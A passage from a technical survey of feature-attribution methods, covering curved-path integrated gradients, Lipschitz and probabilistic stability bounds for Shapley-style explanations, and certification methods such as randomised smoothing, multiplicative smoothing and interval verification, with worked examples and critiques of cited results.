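Projecting the gradient onto the tangent space at every point of the path solves this and gives both models $(0.5,0.5)$. The scores still add up to $f(x)-f(b)$, because the path's direction lies in the tangent space. The method requires a path that stays on the surface. Anders and colleagues instead keep the straight path and use the tangent space at $x$ for every step, since the points in between may not lie on the surface. They found the results more robust than ordinary integrated gradients, but the scores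 may no longer add up to the change in the model's output.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, bend the path but do not project the gradient. They train an autoencoder and look for a sequence of codes $z_0,\dots,z_T$ that minimises

$$\frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\|D(z_{i+1})-D(z_i)\|^2,$$

where $D$ is the decoder. This approximates a geodesic, the shortest path along the learned surface. The search starts from a straight line between the codes of the baseline and the explained image, then adjusts the codes in between. An earlier method, Enhanced Integrated Gradients, simply uses the straight line between the codes, which gives a similar result where the surface is nearly flat.

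In one example, a dog's nose appears early on the curved path, the rest of the picture forms around it, and the classifier's output rises gradually. On the straight path, the output rises quickly and then stays flat, so most of the later gradients add little but noise.

The methods were compared on photographs of pets and flowers. Sensitivity is the largest change in an attribution when the input changes slightly. Infidelity is the average squared error when using the attribution to predict how much the model's output changes between the image and noisy copies of the baseline. Lower is better for both.

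| Method | Sensitivity, pets | Infidelity, pets | Sensitivity, flowers | Infidelity, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path | 0.87 | 7.65 | 0.74 | 15.26 |
| Path from a blurred image | 0.75 | 6.41 | 0.67 | 12.19 |
| Straight path, averaged over noisy copies | 0.42 | 4.30 | 0.38 | 9.81 |
| Path along the learned surface | 0.17 | 1.86 | 0.21 | 3.46 |

The curved path also produced more stable attribution maps than the straight path when the researchers altered images to make the maps misleading. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the maps before and after the change scored between 0.71 and 0.91 with the curved path and between 0.35 and 0.48 with the straight one. But the researchers designed the alterations to mislead the straight-path method, and they acknowledge that new attacks could target the curved-path method.

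The set-up also favours the curved path. Zaher and colleagues trained the classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstructions, so the path runs through images like those the classifiers had learned from. They added plain black and white images to the autoencoder's training data so that the path could start from a standard baseline. This puts a black image on the learned surface, but it doesn't create realistic images between a black image and a photograph of a dog. The path also minimises length and ignores probability, so it can pass through decoder outputs that hardly resemble real data.

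Data in the form of a graph, such as a network of linked papers, has no straight lines between points. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the shortest path through a graph may not be unique, so someone has to choose which path to use.

### Paths that follow the model

More recent methods bend the path according to the model instead of the data, although their names can resemble those of data-based methods. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, propose Geodesic Integrated Gradients, whose path avoids regions where the model's output changes steeply. They trained a network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. The output was nearly constant within each group, but points in the same group got very different scores when the straight path ran along the steep boundary between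 the groups. The new path crosses the boundary quickly and gives more uniform scores, but its definition doesn't require it to stay near the data.

Curved paths can also help with black objects. On a straight path from a black image, a black pixel never changes, so its score is zero whatever the model does with it. On a curved path, the pixel can change and then return to black, so its score can be nonzero.

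Salek and Enguehard also state a theorem that the absolute scores add up to the absolute change in output exactly when the path is a geodesic in their sense, but this is false in general. For $f=x_1-x_2$, every path from $(0,0)$ to $(2,1)$ gives the scores $(2,-1)$. Their absolute values add up to 3, while the output changes by 1. No choice of path can remove the cancellation when the features themselves have opposing effects on the output.

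*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) avoids choosing a baseline image. Its path starts at the explained input and moves towards an input for which the model gives every class the same probability. The method adjusts the image step by step to follow a sequence of target probability distributions. It needs no model of the data, but an input with equal class probabilities need not resemble a real image. Without a smoothness penalty, the changes to the image were speckled. The penalty makes them look more coherent, but not necessarily realistic.

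Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods, including those of Zaher and colleagues and of Salek and Enguehard, on six ImageNet networks. One test reveals pixels in order of their scores and measures how well the scores match the gain in the model's confidence. FRInGe had the highest average on five of the six networks. On Inception-v3, for example, it scored 0.761, compared with 0.673 for the straight path and 0.735 for a path from a blurred image. When only the ranking of the pixels counted, the blurred path did better, with 0.758 against 0.709 for FRInGe. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that the test may favour a path made of blurred images because it hides pixels by blurring them.

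## How far an attribution moves when the input moves

Most people would expect the same model's decisions on two loan applicants to get almost identical explanations if the applicants' records are almost identical, with incomes that differ by a few dollars. But the query points move with the explained input, so the scores depend on how quickly the model's output changes at those points as well as at the applicants' own records. A small Lipschitz constant for the attribution $\phi(f,x)$ would guarantee that similar inputs get similar scores.

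### From the model's smoothness to the scores

Lin and colleagues derive such a guarantee by assuming that the model's output changes by at most $L$ times the distance between any two inputs, realistic or not, and always lies between $-B$ and $B$.

Under baseline and marginal removal, the value function is at least as smooth as the model. Both methods fill in the missing features in the same way for $x$ and $x'$, so each query for $x$ has a matching query for $x'$ that differs only in the known features. The model's outputs on each pair differ by at most $L\|x_S-x'_S\|$. The value function averages these outputs, so it changes by at most the same amount.

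Under conditional removal, the replacement values also change, because they depend on the known features. The change in $v(S)$ then has two parts. Changing the known values while keeping the old replacements contributes at most $L\|x_S-x'_S\|$. Switching to the new replacements contributes at most $2B$ times the total variation distance between the old and new conditional distributions. Lin and colleagues assume that a constant $M$ limits how fast these distributions change:

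$$d_{TV}\bigl(p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S),\,p(x_{\bar S}\mid x'_S)\bigr)\le M\|x_S-x'_S\|\quad\text{for every }S.$$

If the features are independent, the replacements don't depend on the known values, so $M=0$. Otherwise, the value function's Lipschitz constant is at most $L+2BM$.

The last step goes from the value function to the scores, with the same factor of $2\sqrt d$ as in the model-change theorem. For Shapley values and occlusion, the input-change theorem is

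$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f,x')\|_2\le 2\sqrt d\;G\,\|x-x'\|_2,\qquad G=\begin{cases}L&\text{baseline or marginal}\\L+2BM&\text{conditional.}\end{cases}$$

The theorem also gives a factor of $2\sqrt d$ for the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's effect equally over all subsets instead of over all orders. Lin and colleagues separately prove that the Banzhaf scores move by at most $2^{1-d/2}$ times the Euclidean distance between the two lists of $2^d$ subset values. If no value changes by more than $D$, that distance is at most $2^{d/2}D$, so the scores move by at most $2D$, however many features there are. With 100 features, the factor is 2 instead of 20. The drawback is that Banzhaf scores don't generally add up to the prediction's difference from the starting value.

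### How fast the conditional distribution changes

For jointly Gaussian features with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, Lin and colleagues show that one can take

$$M=\tfrac12\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma^{-1})-\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma^{-1})},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. For two standard normal features with correlation $\rho\ge0$, the eigenvalues of $\Sigma^{-1}$ are $1/(1-\rho)$ and $1/(1+\rho)$, so

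$$M=\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

The table takes $L=B=1$. Its last column gives a sharper bound, explained below.

| Correlation | $M$ | Removal factor $L+2BM$ | Sharper removal factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 2.2 | 1.12 |
| 0.85 | 1.24 | 3.5 | 1.31 |
| 0.99 | 4.99 | 11.0 | 1.41 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 1.41 |

Baseline and marginal removal have a factor of 1 in every row. So the rule that protects better against changes in the model's behavior away from the data has the weaker guarantee when the input moves. Lin and colleagues present this as a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness.

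Much of the difference comes from the proof's use of total variation distance to measure change. Lin and colleagues attribute the infinite bound at correlation 1 to their loose bound on this distance, but $M$ would be infinite even with the exact distance. When one feature determines the other, each conditional distribution puts all its probability on a single value, and the total variation distance between two such distributions is 1 whenever their values differ, however slightly.

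A better comparison pairs the replacement values by using the same random $z$ for both inputs. Suppose the first feature is known and changes by $\delta$, and write the missing feature as $\rho x_1+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,z$. The two queries then differ by $\delta$ in the first feature and $\rho\delta$ in the second, so they are $\sqrt{1+\rho^2}\,\delta$ apart. The value function therefore changes by at most $L\sqrt{1+\rho^2}\,\delta$, where $\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$ is at most $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$.

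Even this bound can overstate how far the scores move. For $f=x_1$ and a correlation of 0.85, the Shapley scores move at most 1.00 times as far as the input under marginal removal, where the bound is 2.83, and at most 1.10 times as far under conditional removal, where the bound with the sharper factor is 3.71.

With more features, conditional removal can be much less stable than the model. Suppose two standard normal columns with correlation 0.99 record income from two sources. A third column is their difference, rescaled and mixed with noise so that its variance is 1, a quarter of it from the noise. The model returns the third column. If only an applicant's first column rises by 0.1, the altered record is still quite ordinary, and neither the prediction nor the marginal scores change. But under conditional removal, $v(\{1,2\})$ is the expected value of the third column given the first two,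 which rises by about 0.6.

The comparison can also go the other way, because the constant $L$ has to cover inputs that never occur. Suppose the two income columns always agree and the model is

$$f(x)=x_1+100(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

On real records this equals $x_1$. When an applicant moves from $(1,1)$ to $(1.01,1.01)$, the prediction rises by 0.01. Baseline removal with reference $(0,0)$ computes $v(\{1\})$ from the model's outputs at $(1,0)$ and then $(1.01,0)$, which are 101 and 103.02, so the value rises by 2.02. Conditional removal fills in the second column with the same number as the first, so $v(\{1\})$ rises by only 0.01. If a model is smooth on the data but steep elsewhere, conditional removal can therefore also give steadier attributions when the input moves.

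Methods that use density directly have further sources of instability. JBshap's value function can change quickly wherever the density does. With ManifoldShap, a small change in the input can move a query across the region's boundary. If only two queries are inside the region and their predictions are 0 and 1, losing one changes $v(S)$ by 0.5.

### Smoother models in practice

Lin and colleagues first checked the theorem with a logistic regression on the four simulated features from their model-change test. They added random noise to 50 records and recorded the largest change in the Shapley scores for each noise magnitude. The changes stayed below the theorem's bound and were largest for conditional removal. Multiplying the model's coefficients by a constant multiplied the rate of change by about the same constant, as the theorem predicts.

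The bound was loose even for baseline and marginal removal. With the coefficients that generated the labels, $L$ is about 1.48, so the bound is about 5.9 per unit of distance. But the model returns a probability, so no value can change by more than 1, and the four scores can't move a total distance of more than 4. The theorem is therefore uninformative for input moves longer than about 0.7, and the tests used moves of up to 2.

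The researchers then trained neural networks with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Smaller weights reduce an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, so more weight decay should make the scores steadier. It did so on three image datasets, including MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and on data about 4,898 white wines, where the effect appeared under all three removal rules.

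Lin and colleagues found similar results when they compared scores by correlation, which ignores their overall size, so weight decay probably doesn't make the scores steadier only by shrinking them. Accuracy changed little on the wine data, the digits and CIFAR-10, but strong weight decay reduced it on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. All the noise was random, so these tests show typical changes, not the worst an attacker could cause.

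### Why gradients need a smoother model

A gradient attribution is stable only if the gradient changes slowly as the input moves. Limiting how fast the output changes doesn't guarantee this. For example, $f(x)=|x|$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but moving the input from $x=-0.001$ to $x=0.001$ changes the gradient from −1 to +1. Networks built from ReLU units, which return zero for negative inputs, consist of linear pieces that meet at similar kinks.

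In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) bound how much the gradient changes when the input moves a small distance $\delta$. If the model has second derivatives, the change is at most about $\delta$ times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of those derivatives. The researchers therefore penalize this curvature during training.

They also analyse SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input and needs no retraining. If the model's output never exceeds $F$ in absolute value and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, SmoothGrad's Lipschitz constant is at most $2F/\sigma^2$. For $F=1$, this bound is 200 at $\sigma=0.1$ and 2 at $\sigma=1$. In the $|x|$ example, noise with $\sigma=0.1$ reduces the gradient's jump of 2 to a change of about 0.016.

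More noise strengthens the guarantee but moves the queries further from the data. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so noise of 0.1 in each moves the image by about 5.5. The averaged gradient is steady partly because it describes the model's behaviour over many unrealistic images.

Wang and colleagues attacked attributions on CIFAR-10, flower photographs and ImageNet by searching for small image changes that altered the attribution map but not the predicted class. SmoothGrad was more robust than the plain gradient and integrated gradients on most measures. The curvature penalty also made attributions more robust, without a significant loss of accuracy.

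Integrated gradients can jump as well. Take $f(x)=\max(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$. On the straight path to $(1,0.999)$, the first feature is always larger, so the scores are $(1,0)$. At $(0.999,1)$, they are $(0,1)$. The input has moved by only 0.0014, but all the credit has moved from the first feature to the second. Both inputs are realistic if the features are two income columns with nearly equal values. Baseline Shapley values hardly change here, going from $(0.5005,0.4995)$ to $(0.4995,0.5005)$, because they are computed from differences in output instead of slopes.

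Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Lipschitzness and The Stable Rank for Comparing Explanation Models*, note that integrated gradients may not be Lipschitz, but are if the model's gradient is. They also prove a bound that uses only the smoothness of the model's output, with a constant of $3L$ times the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance between data points. If the farthest points are 10 apart and the closest 0.001, the constant is $30{,}000L$. For continuous data, the smallest distance can be arbitrarily close to zero.

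### Astuteness

A Lipschitz constant describes the worst pair of inputs, which may never occur. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, instead ask how often two nearby data points get similar explanations. They call this probability the explainer's astuteness:

$$A_{r,\lambda}=\mathbb P\bigl(\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|\le\lambda\|x-x'\|\;\big|\;\|x-x'\|\le r\bigr),$$

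where $x$ and $x'$ both come from the data distribution. An astuteness of 0.9 means that the scores move at most $\lambda$ times as far as the input for 90% of pairs within distance $r$.

Khan and colleagues define the model's smoothness in the same way, as the share of nearby pairs of inputs whose predictions differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs. They show that if this share is at least $1-\alpha$, occlusion has an astuteness of at least $1-\alpha$ with $\lambda=2\sqrt d\,L$. For SHAP, $\lambda$ is the same but the guaranteed astuteness is lower, because the result also requires the model to be smooth on inputs with some features set to zero. They therefore assume that the data distribution includes such masked inputs.

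The result for occlusion needs an extra assumption, contrary to what they say. Consider again the model $x_1+100(x_1-x_2)^2$, with real records spread along the line $x_1=x_2$ between 1 and 2. The prediction changes by at most $L=0.71$ times the distance between any two records, so the result implies an astuteness of 1 at $\lambda=2$. But the occlusion score of the second column is $f(t,t)-f(t,0)=-100t^2$, which moves more than 140 times as far as the input, so the true astuteness is 0. Smoothness between real records doesn't guarantee smooth explanations when the explainer queries the model at other points.

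In experiments, smoother models had more astute explainers. Khan and colleagues trained the same network with strong, weak and no limits on its Lipschitz constant, and astuteness reached 1 at smaller $\lambda$ when the limit was stronger. They also compared measured astuteness with the bound for four kinds of model on seven datasets. The average gap ranged from 0.003 to 0.761 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bound was sometimes nearly useless. They set $r$ to the median distance between training records, so about half of all pairs counted as neighbours.

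The theory also doesn't predict which explainer will be most astute. RISE's constant in the theorems is half of SHAP's, but RISE was consistently less astute in the tests. On four further datasets, LIME was more astute than SHAP for every neural network, while SHAP was more astute for logistic regression on three of the four.

Some explainers are unstable no matter how smooth the model is. LIME can sort numerical features into bins before it explains a prediction. Two people aged 29 and 30 might fall into different bins and get very different explanations, while people aged 30 and 39 could share a bin and get the same one.

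### Which inputs count as neighbours

Measuring stability requires a set of inputs that should have similar explanations. The simplest choice is copies of the explained input with random noise added. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) average the change in the attribution over small random perturbations and convert the average $\Delta$ into an index, $1/(1+\Delta)$. Integrated gradients scored 0.992 on CIFAR-10.

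Sengupta and colleagues point out that an explainer that returns the same scores for every input gets a perfect 1 on that index, even though its scores give no information about the model. If $\Delta$ is an ordinary distance, the index also depends on the scale of the scores. For an explainer with $\Delta=1$, dividing all the scores by 100 raises the index from 0.5 to 0.99.

Noise can also change the prediction, and then the explanation should probably change too. In an example from *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025), the network misclassified about half the copies of an image when uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel was added, and 85% when the limit was 0.06. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.04, it classified only about 25 of 1,000 copies correctly. An attribution method tested on such images may look unstable because the network itself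 is unstable.

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) create more realistic neighbours by moving each input towards real data (*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*). They divide the records into clusters and choose a typical record near the explained input's own cluster. They usually move each numerical feature about 5% of the way towards that record, and sometimes copy a categorical feature from it. They discard any neighbour whose predicted class differs from the original input's, then average the rank correlations between the remaining neighbours' attributions and the original attribution.

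These neighbours gave higher robustness scores than random noise did. However, Vascotto and colleagues had listed this result in advance as a property a good robustness measure should have, so it can't serve as evidence for the measure. The two methods also move the input by different distances, and shorter moves alone would raise the scores.

Vascotto and colleagues ran a better test, which checked whether the robustness scores could identify difficult records. They trained three networks per dataset and compared the scores of records the networks agreed on with those of records they disagreed on. The table gives the probability that a random record from the first group has a higher score than a random record from the second, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The attributions combine the rankings from three methods.

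| Dataset | Neighbours near the data | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Beans | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Cancer | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| White wine | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Census income | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Bank marketing | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Home-equity loans | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Ocean | 0.52 | 0.44 |

The realistic neighbours did better on five datasets, often by a small margin, but clearly worse on the census data. The researchers had removed strongly correlated features beforehand, which makes random noise less likely to produce impossible records. The advantage of realistic neighbours might be larger without that step.

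Kiourti and colleagues define a neighbour as an input within a distance $\rho$ of the explained input for which the model's logit for the predicted class (the score before conversion to a probability) differs by at most $\delta$. They train a separate generative adversarial network for each image to produce such neighbours, which takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture.

Kiourti and colleagues compared attribution methods on well-trained and badly trained networks, with accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9% on CIFAR-10. With their choice of neighbouring inputs, the methods ranked in the same order for both networks on every dataset. An older measure, which uses nearby training images, ranked integrated gradients last for the good CIFAR-10 network and fourth for the bad one. They see a stable ranking as evidence that their measure reflects the attribution method rather than the quality of the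 model.

This separation can't be complete, because a removal-based score is only as steady as the model at its query points. The generated images may also not be similar in the intended sense. The examples allow logits to differ by 5, enough to change the odds of the predicted class by a factor of about 150 if the other logits stay the same. The training penalty, as published, is positive until the logit has fallen by $\delta$ and zero after that. It therefore pushes the outputs apart, and only a separate term that preserves the predicted class limits this.

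Inputs with the same output can also need different explanations. If a lender accepts either of two documents, an applicant with only the first and an applicant with only the second get the same prediction for different reasons. A limit on the distance between inputs helps exclude such pairs, but the generator doesn't enforce one explicitly. It is trained with copies of the original image to keep its outputs close to that image.

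Kiourti and colleagues also found a possible tradeoff between robustness and fidelity, which measures how well the scores predict the drop in the logit when some pixels are replaced. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity. Measuring fidelity also involves altering images, so it isn't a neutral measure.

### When the explained input is itself unlike the data

Lin and colleagues assume that the explained input lies in the support of the data. Noise easily breaks this assumption. In their test with two identical features, adding noise gave the two features different values in almost every record, which never happens in the data.

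To see what each method does with such an input, suppose the two home-ownership columns always agree in the training data, but a data-entry error produces the record $(1,0)$. The model returns 0 at $(0,0)$, 1 at $(1,1)$ and some number $s$ at $(1,0)$. The methods must explain $s$, which the training data don't determine.

| Method | Scores for $(1,0)$ |
|---|---|
| Baseline removal, reference $(0,0)$ | $(s,\;0)$ |
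| Marginal removal | $(s/2,\;s/2-0.5)$ |
| Conditional removal | $(0.25+s/2,\;s/2-0.75)$ |
| JBshap, reference $(0,0)$ | $(0,\;0)$ |
| ManifoldShap | none |

Conditional scores don't depend on $s$ for real applicants, but here they depend on it as much as marginal scores do, because when every feature is known, the calculation uses the model's prediction for the record itself.

If the data had a third column, such as age, hiding it by conditional removal would require the ages of people with the record $(1,0)$. There are no such people, so the result would be undefined. Software may still return an answer. A Gaussian estimator applies its linear formula to any input, however far from the training data. With a correlation of 0.85, for instance, its estimate of the first feature would be 8.5 when the second is 10, even if no training record is near those values. A generator or surrogate network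 also returns an answer, but its training data don't directly constrain that answer.

JBshap fails less obviously. The density at $(1,0)$ is zero, so the scores don't depend on $s$, the model's prediction for the applicant. The first column's score is always $-0.5f(0,0)$, which depends on the prediction for the reference record, and the second's is always 0. If every query that keeps at least one of the input's values has zero density, every feature gets the same score, $-f(b)p(b)/d$.

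ManifoldShap gives no explanation for $(1,0)$ because the point lies outside its region $\mathcal Z$. This may be more useful to an auditor than a set of scores, since it shows that the record needs checking.

A gradient can be computed wherever the model is differentiable, but projecting it requires a tangent space, which exists only on the surface. If the two income columns normally agree and a record contains $(1,3)$, one could use the tangent direction at the nearest realistic record, $(2,2)$. On a curved surface, two points far from each other may be equally close to the record, and the choice between them can completely change the projected gradient.

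## Certificates for attributions

Testing an explainer on sampled neighbours can reveal instability but can't rule it out. A certificate proves a limit that holds for every input in a defined set, or for a stated share of them. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey still listed as an open question whether one can certify a bound on how much an attribution map changes when the input moves by at most $\epsilon$. Global Lipschitz bounds are one loose answer. Tighter certificates cover only a smoothed map, a selected set of features or the accuracy of a calculation. Many of them also depend on how the model handles noise or blank patches.

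### Randomised smoothing, pixel by pixel

Randomised smoothing began as a way to protect classifiers. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common class. If the input moves a short distance compared with the noise, the old and new clouds of noisy copies overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. When a share $p$ of the copies of $x$ get some class and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the share at another input $x'$ is at least

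$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|x'-x\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For example, with $p=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.15$, a move of 0.10 leaves the share at 73% or more. The class keeps its majority for any move shorter than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Nobody can try every possible noisy copy, so the method estimates a lower limit for $p$ from a sample, and the guarantee holds with a stated confidence.

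Levine and colleagues applied this idea to attributions in 2019. They proved a lower limit on how many of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels stay the same when the image moves. This gives one number per image, and a few unstable pixels can drag it down. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. They treat the attribution map as a segmentation, which is a labelling of every pixel in an image, with the labels "important" and "unimportant". Their method has four steps:

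1. Add noise with $\sigma=0.15$ to the image 100 times and compute an attribution map for each copy.
2. In each map, label the top $K$% of pixels 1 and the rest 0.
3. For each pixel, test whether one label would occur in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies.
4. Give the pixel that label if the test succeeds, and otherwise abstain.

Since $0.15\times\Phi^{-1}(0.75)\approx0.10$, the certified radius is 0.10. With 99.9% confidence, a labelled pixel keeps its label in most noisy copies when the image changes by up to 0.10 in any direction and the model, attribution method and $K$ stay fixed. Anani and colleagues state that the output for such a pixel stays the same, which is slightly too strong. Near the edge of the radius, the share of copies with that label can drop below 75%, and the method would then abstain.

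The certificate covers the smoothed map of ones and zeros, but not the size of any score or the explainer's map for the clean image.

More noise gives a larger radius but makes the model less reliable, and most methods certify fewer pixels at radii of 0.17 and 0.22 than at 0.10. A stricter threshold also increases the radius but needs more samples. Raising the threshold from 75% to 95% left no pixels certified, because even full agreement among 100 copies is not enough at 95%. If the true share were exactly 95%, all 100 copies would agree with probability $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, which is more than the 0.1% that the confidence level allows.

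Anani and colleagues compared twelve attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. They certified almost no input-pixel attributions for the plain gradient, integrated gradients and input × gradient. RISE, which averages predictions over random masks, had the most certified pixels. Next came layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the prediction backwards through the network by fixed rules. Certifying RISE takes a lot of computation, because it uses 6,000 masks per image and the certificate repeats the calculation for 100 noisy copies.

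Another test placed four images of different classes in a grid and measured how many of the certified important pixels fell in the correct quarter. RISE, LRP and occlusion scored almost perfectly when only the top 10% of pixels counted as important.

Certification rates were higher for attributions to the last spatial layer of the network, which are coarse maps enlarged to the size of the image. The plain gradient had some of the highest rates there, but only because its map was a nearly constant grid pattern. The gradient did no better than chance at locating the correct quarter of the image. A high certification rate, like a high stability index, can therefore come from a map with little information about the model.

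### Stability of a selected feature set

Many people use an attribution only to select features, such as the quarter of an image's patches with the highest SHAP scores. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, show that such a selection can be fragile. In their example, a Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, classified a photograph as a goldfish. It still did so with 96% probability when all pixels outside the selected quarter were set to zero. When one more patch was restored, it classified the image as an axolotl.

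A selection of features is hard-stable with radius $r$ if revealing any $r$ or fewer of the other features leaves the predicted class unchanged. Checking every combination is impractical for large radii. If 16 of 64 patches are selected, the other 48 can be revealed in $2^{48}$, or about 280 trillion, combinations.

Xue and colleagues avoid the search by smoothing the model. Their multiplicative smoothing, or MuS, replaces the classifier $h$ with

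$$f(x)=\mathbb E_m\bigl[h(x\odot m)\bigr],$$

where each entry of the random mask $m$ is 1 with probability $\lambda$ and 0 otherwise, and $\odot$ multiplies the input by the mask, feature by feature. Revealing one more feature can affect $h$ only when the mask keeps that feature, which happens with probability $\lambda$. Each class probability lies between 0 and 1, so its average moves by at most $\lambda$ per revealed feature. The top class can lose $\lambda r$ while the runner-up gains $\lambda r$, and the top class is therefore safe up to

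$$r=\frac{\text{top probability}-\text{runner-up probability}}{2\lambda}.$$

The gap between the probabilities is at most 1, so the radius can't exceed $1/(2\lambda)$. This limit is one feature for $\lambda=1/2$, two for $1/4$ and four for $1/8$. With $\lambda=1/4$ and a gap of 0.6, the radius is 1.2, which guarantees stability when one extra patch appears.

This certificate keeps the image, the selection and the smoothed model fixed and allows up to $r$ other features to appear. It involves no sampling error. If each of 64 patches had its own independent coin flip, computing the exact average would require $2^{64}$ masks. Xue and colleagues instead derive all the flips from one random number that takes only 64 values, so 64 runs of $h$ give the exact average. This is valid because the proof doesn't require the flips to be independent.

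The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier $f$, not to the original classifier $h$. Stronger smoothing also lowers accuracy, more for the convolutional network ResNet50 than for the two transformers tested. The certified radii are probably far smaller than the true ones. When the researchers searched for harmful additions to SHAP selections, the smoothed model often withstood changes to as many as half of the features. A failed search doesn't prove stability, so the true radius lies between the certified radius and the one the search suggests.

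### Estimating the share of harmless additions

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines soft stability, which measures the share of feature additions that leave the predicted class unchanged instead of requiring that all of them do. The stability rate $s_r$ is the probability that the class stays the same after revealing a random set of at most $r$ features outside the attribution, with every such set equally likely.

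To estimate it, they draw $N$ sets independently, run the model on each and record the share $\hat s_r$ that leaves the class unchanged. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent yes-or-no results can stray from the true probability:

$$\mathbb P\bigl(|\hat s_r-s_r|\ge\epsilon\bigr)\le 2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right side to a failure probability $\delta$ gives $N\ge\ln(2/\delta)/(2\epsilon^2)$. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, this is $\ln(40)/0.02=184.4$, so 185 draws are enough. This count doesn't depend on the model or the number of features. Unlike MuS, the method certifies the original model without smoothing it.

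An auditor who certifies 1,000 applicants this way should expect up to 50 wrong certificates. If the auditor divides the failure probability allowed for each certificate by 1,000, all 1,000 are correct with 95% confidence. This takes only 530 draws per applicant.

Jin and colleagues also give a test for hard stability that needs fewer draws. If the true rate is below $1-\epsilon$, all $N$ draws succeed with probability below $(1-\epsilon)^N$. With the same tolerance ($\epsilon=0.1$) and failure probability (0.05), $N$ must be at least $\ln(0.05)/\ln(0.9)\approx 28.4$, so 29 successes in a row are enough.

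Those 29 successes show, with 95% confidence, that at most 10% of the additions change the class, but they don't prove hard stability. Suppose an image has 196 patches and the explainer selects 49. There are 529,544 ways to reveal up to three others, so about 53,000 of them could still change the class. If exactly one did, finding it with 95% probability would take about 1.6 million random draws, roughly three times as many checks as testing every set once.

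The stability rate can also be high when adding one particular patch always changes the prediction. About 98% of the sets in this example contain exactly three patches, and any given patch belongs to only 2% of the sets. Such a patch could therefore leave the rate at 98%, although the selection isn't hard-stable even for one addition.

Jin and colleagues tested the method with $\epsilon=\delta=0.1$, which requires 150 draws. They used 2,000 ImageNet images and 10,653 tweets from TweetEval, a collection of tasks such as detecting irony and hate speech. Each explanation kept the top 25% of image patches or tokens (the units of text that a language model reads). For images, selections from LIME and SHAP were the most stable, and every attribution method beat a random selection. For the language model RoBERTa, the methods were harder to tell apart.

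Jin and colleagues conclude that their certificates are stronger than those from MuS, which guarantee nothing beyond a radius of $1/(2\lambda)$. But the two aren't directly comparable, because MuS proves that no addition within the radius changes the class, while their sampling method estimates how many additions do. They acknowledge that their certificates don't protect against an adversary who picks the worst addition, and that the results depend on how one masks the missing features.

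Mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, often improved the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. Any model of masked inputs is a sum of terms, each of which appears only when a particular set of features is visible. Random masking multiplies a term for $k$ features by $\lambda^k$. For $\lambda=0.5$, an effect that requires three patches together shrinks to an eighth of its size, so revealing a few more patches is less likely to cause a sudden change. The resulting theorem assumes a fixed distance to the decision boundary, but smoothing can shrink that distance too.

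### Bounds from formal verification

Verification software proves statements about every point in a continuous region without sampling. Its simplest tool, interval arithmetic, starts with a lower and an upper limit on each input feature. The lowest possible value of a weighted sum combines positive weights with lower limits and negative weights with upper limits, and the highest does the reverse. A ReLU unit replaces negative limits with zero. Repeating these steps layer by layer gives limits on the network's output.

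The same idea can bound a gradient, because the slope of a ReLU unit is 1 when its input is positive and 0 when it is negative. Take the small network

$$f(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

at $(1,1)$, and let each feature move by up to 0.2. The input to the first unit lies between 0.6 and 1.4, so that unit is always on. The input to the other lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so its slope can be anything from 0 to 1. The gradient is therefore between 1 and 2 for $x_1$ and between 2 and 3 for $x_2$. This proves that $x_1$ never has the larger gradient anywhere in the region, with the model fixed and no chance of error. The intervals are still looser than the truth. They allow a gradient of $(1,2)$, but the real values are $(2,2)$ and $(1,3)$, because both components depend on the same unit. In deep networks this slack builds up from layer to layer.

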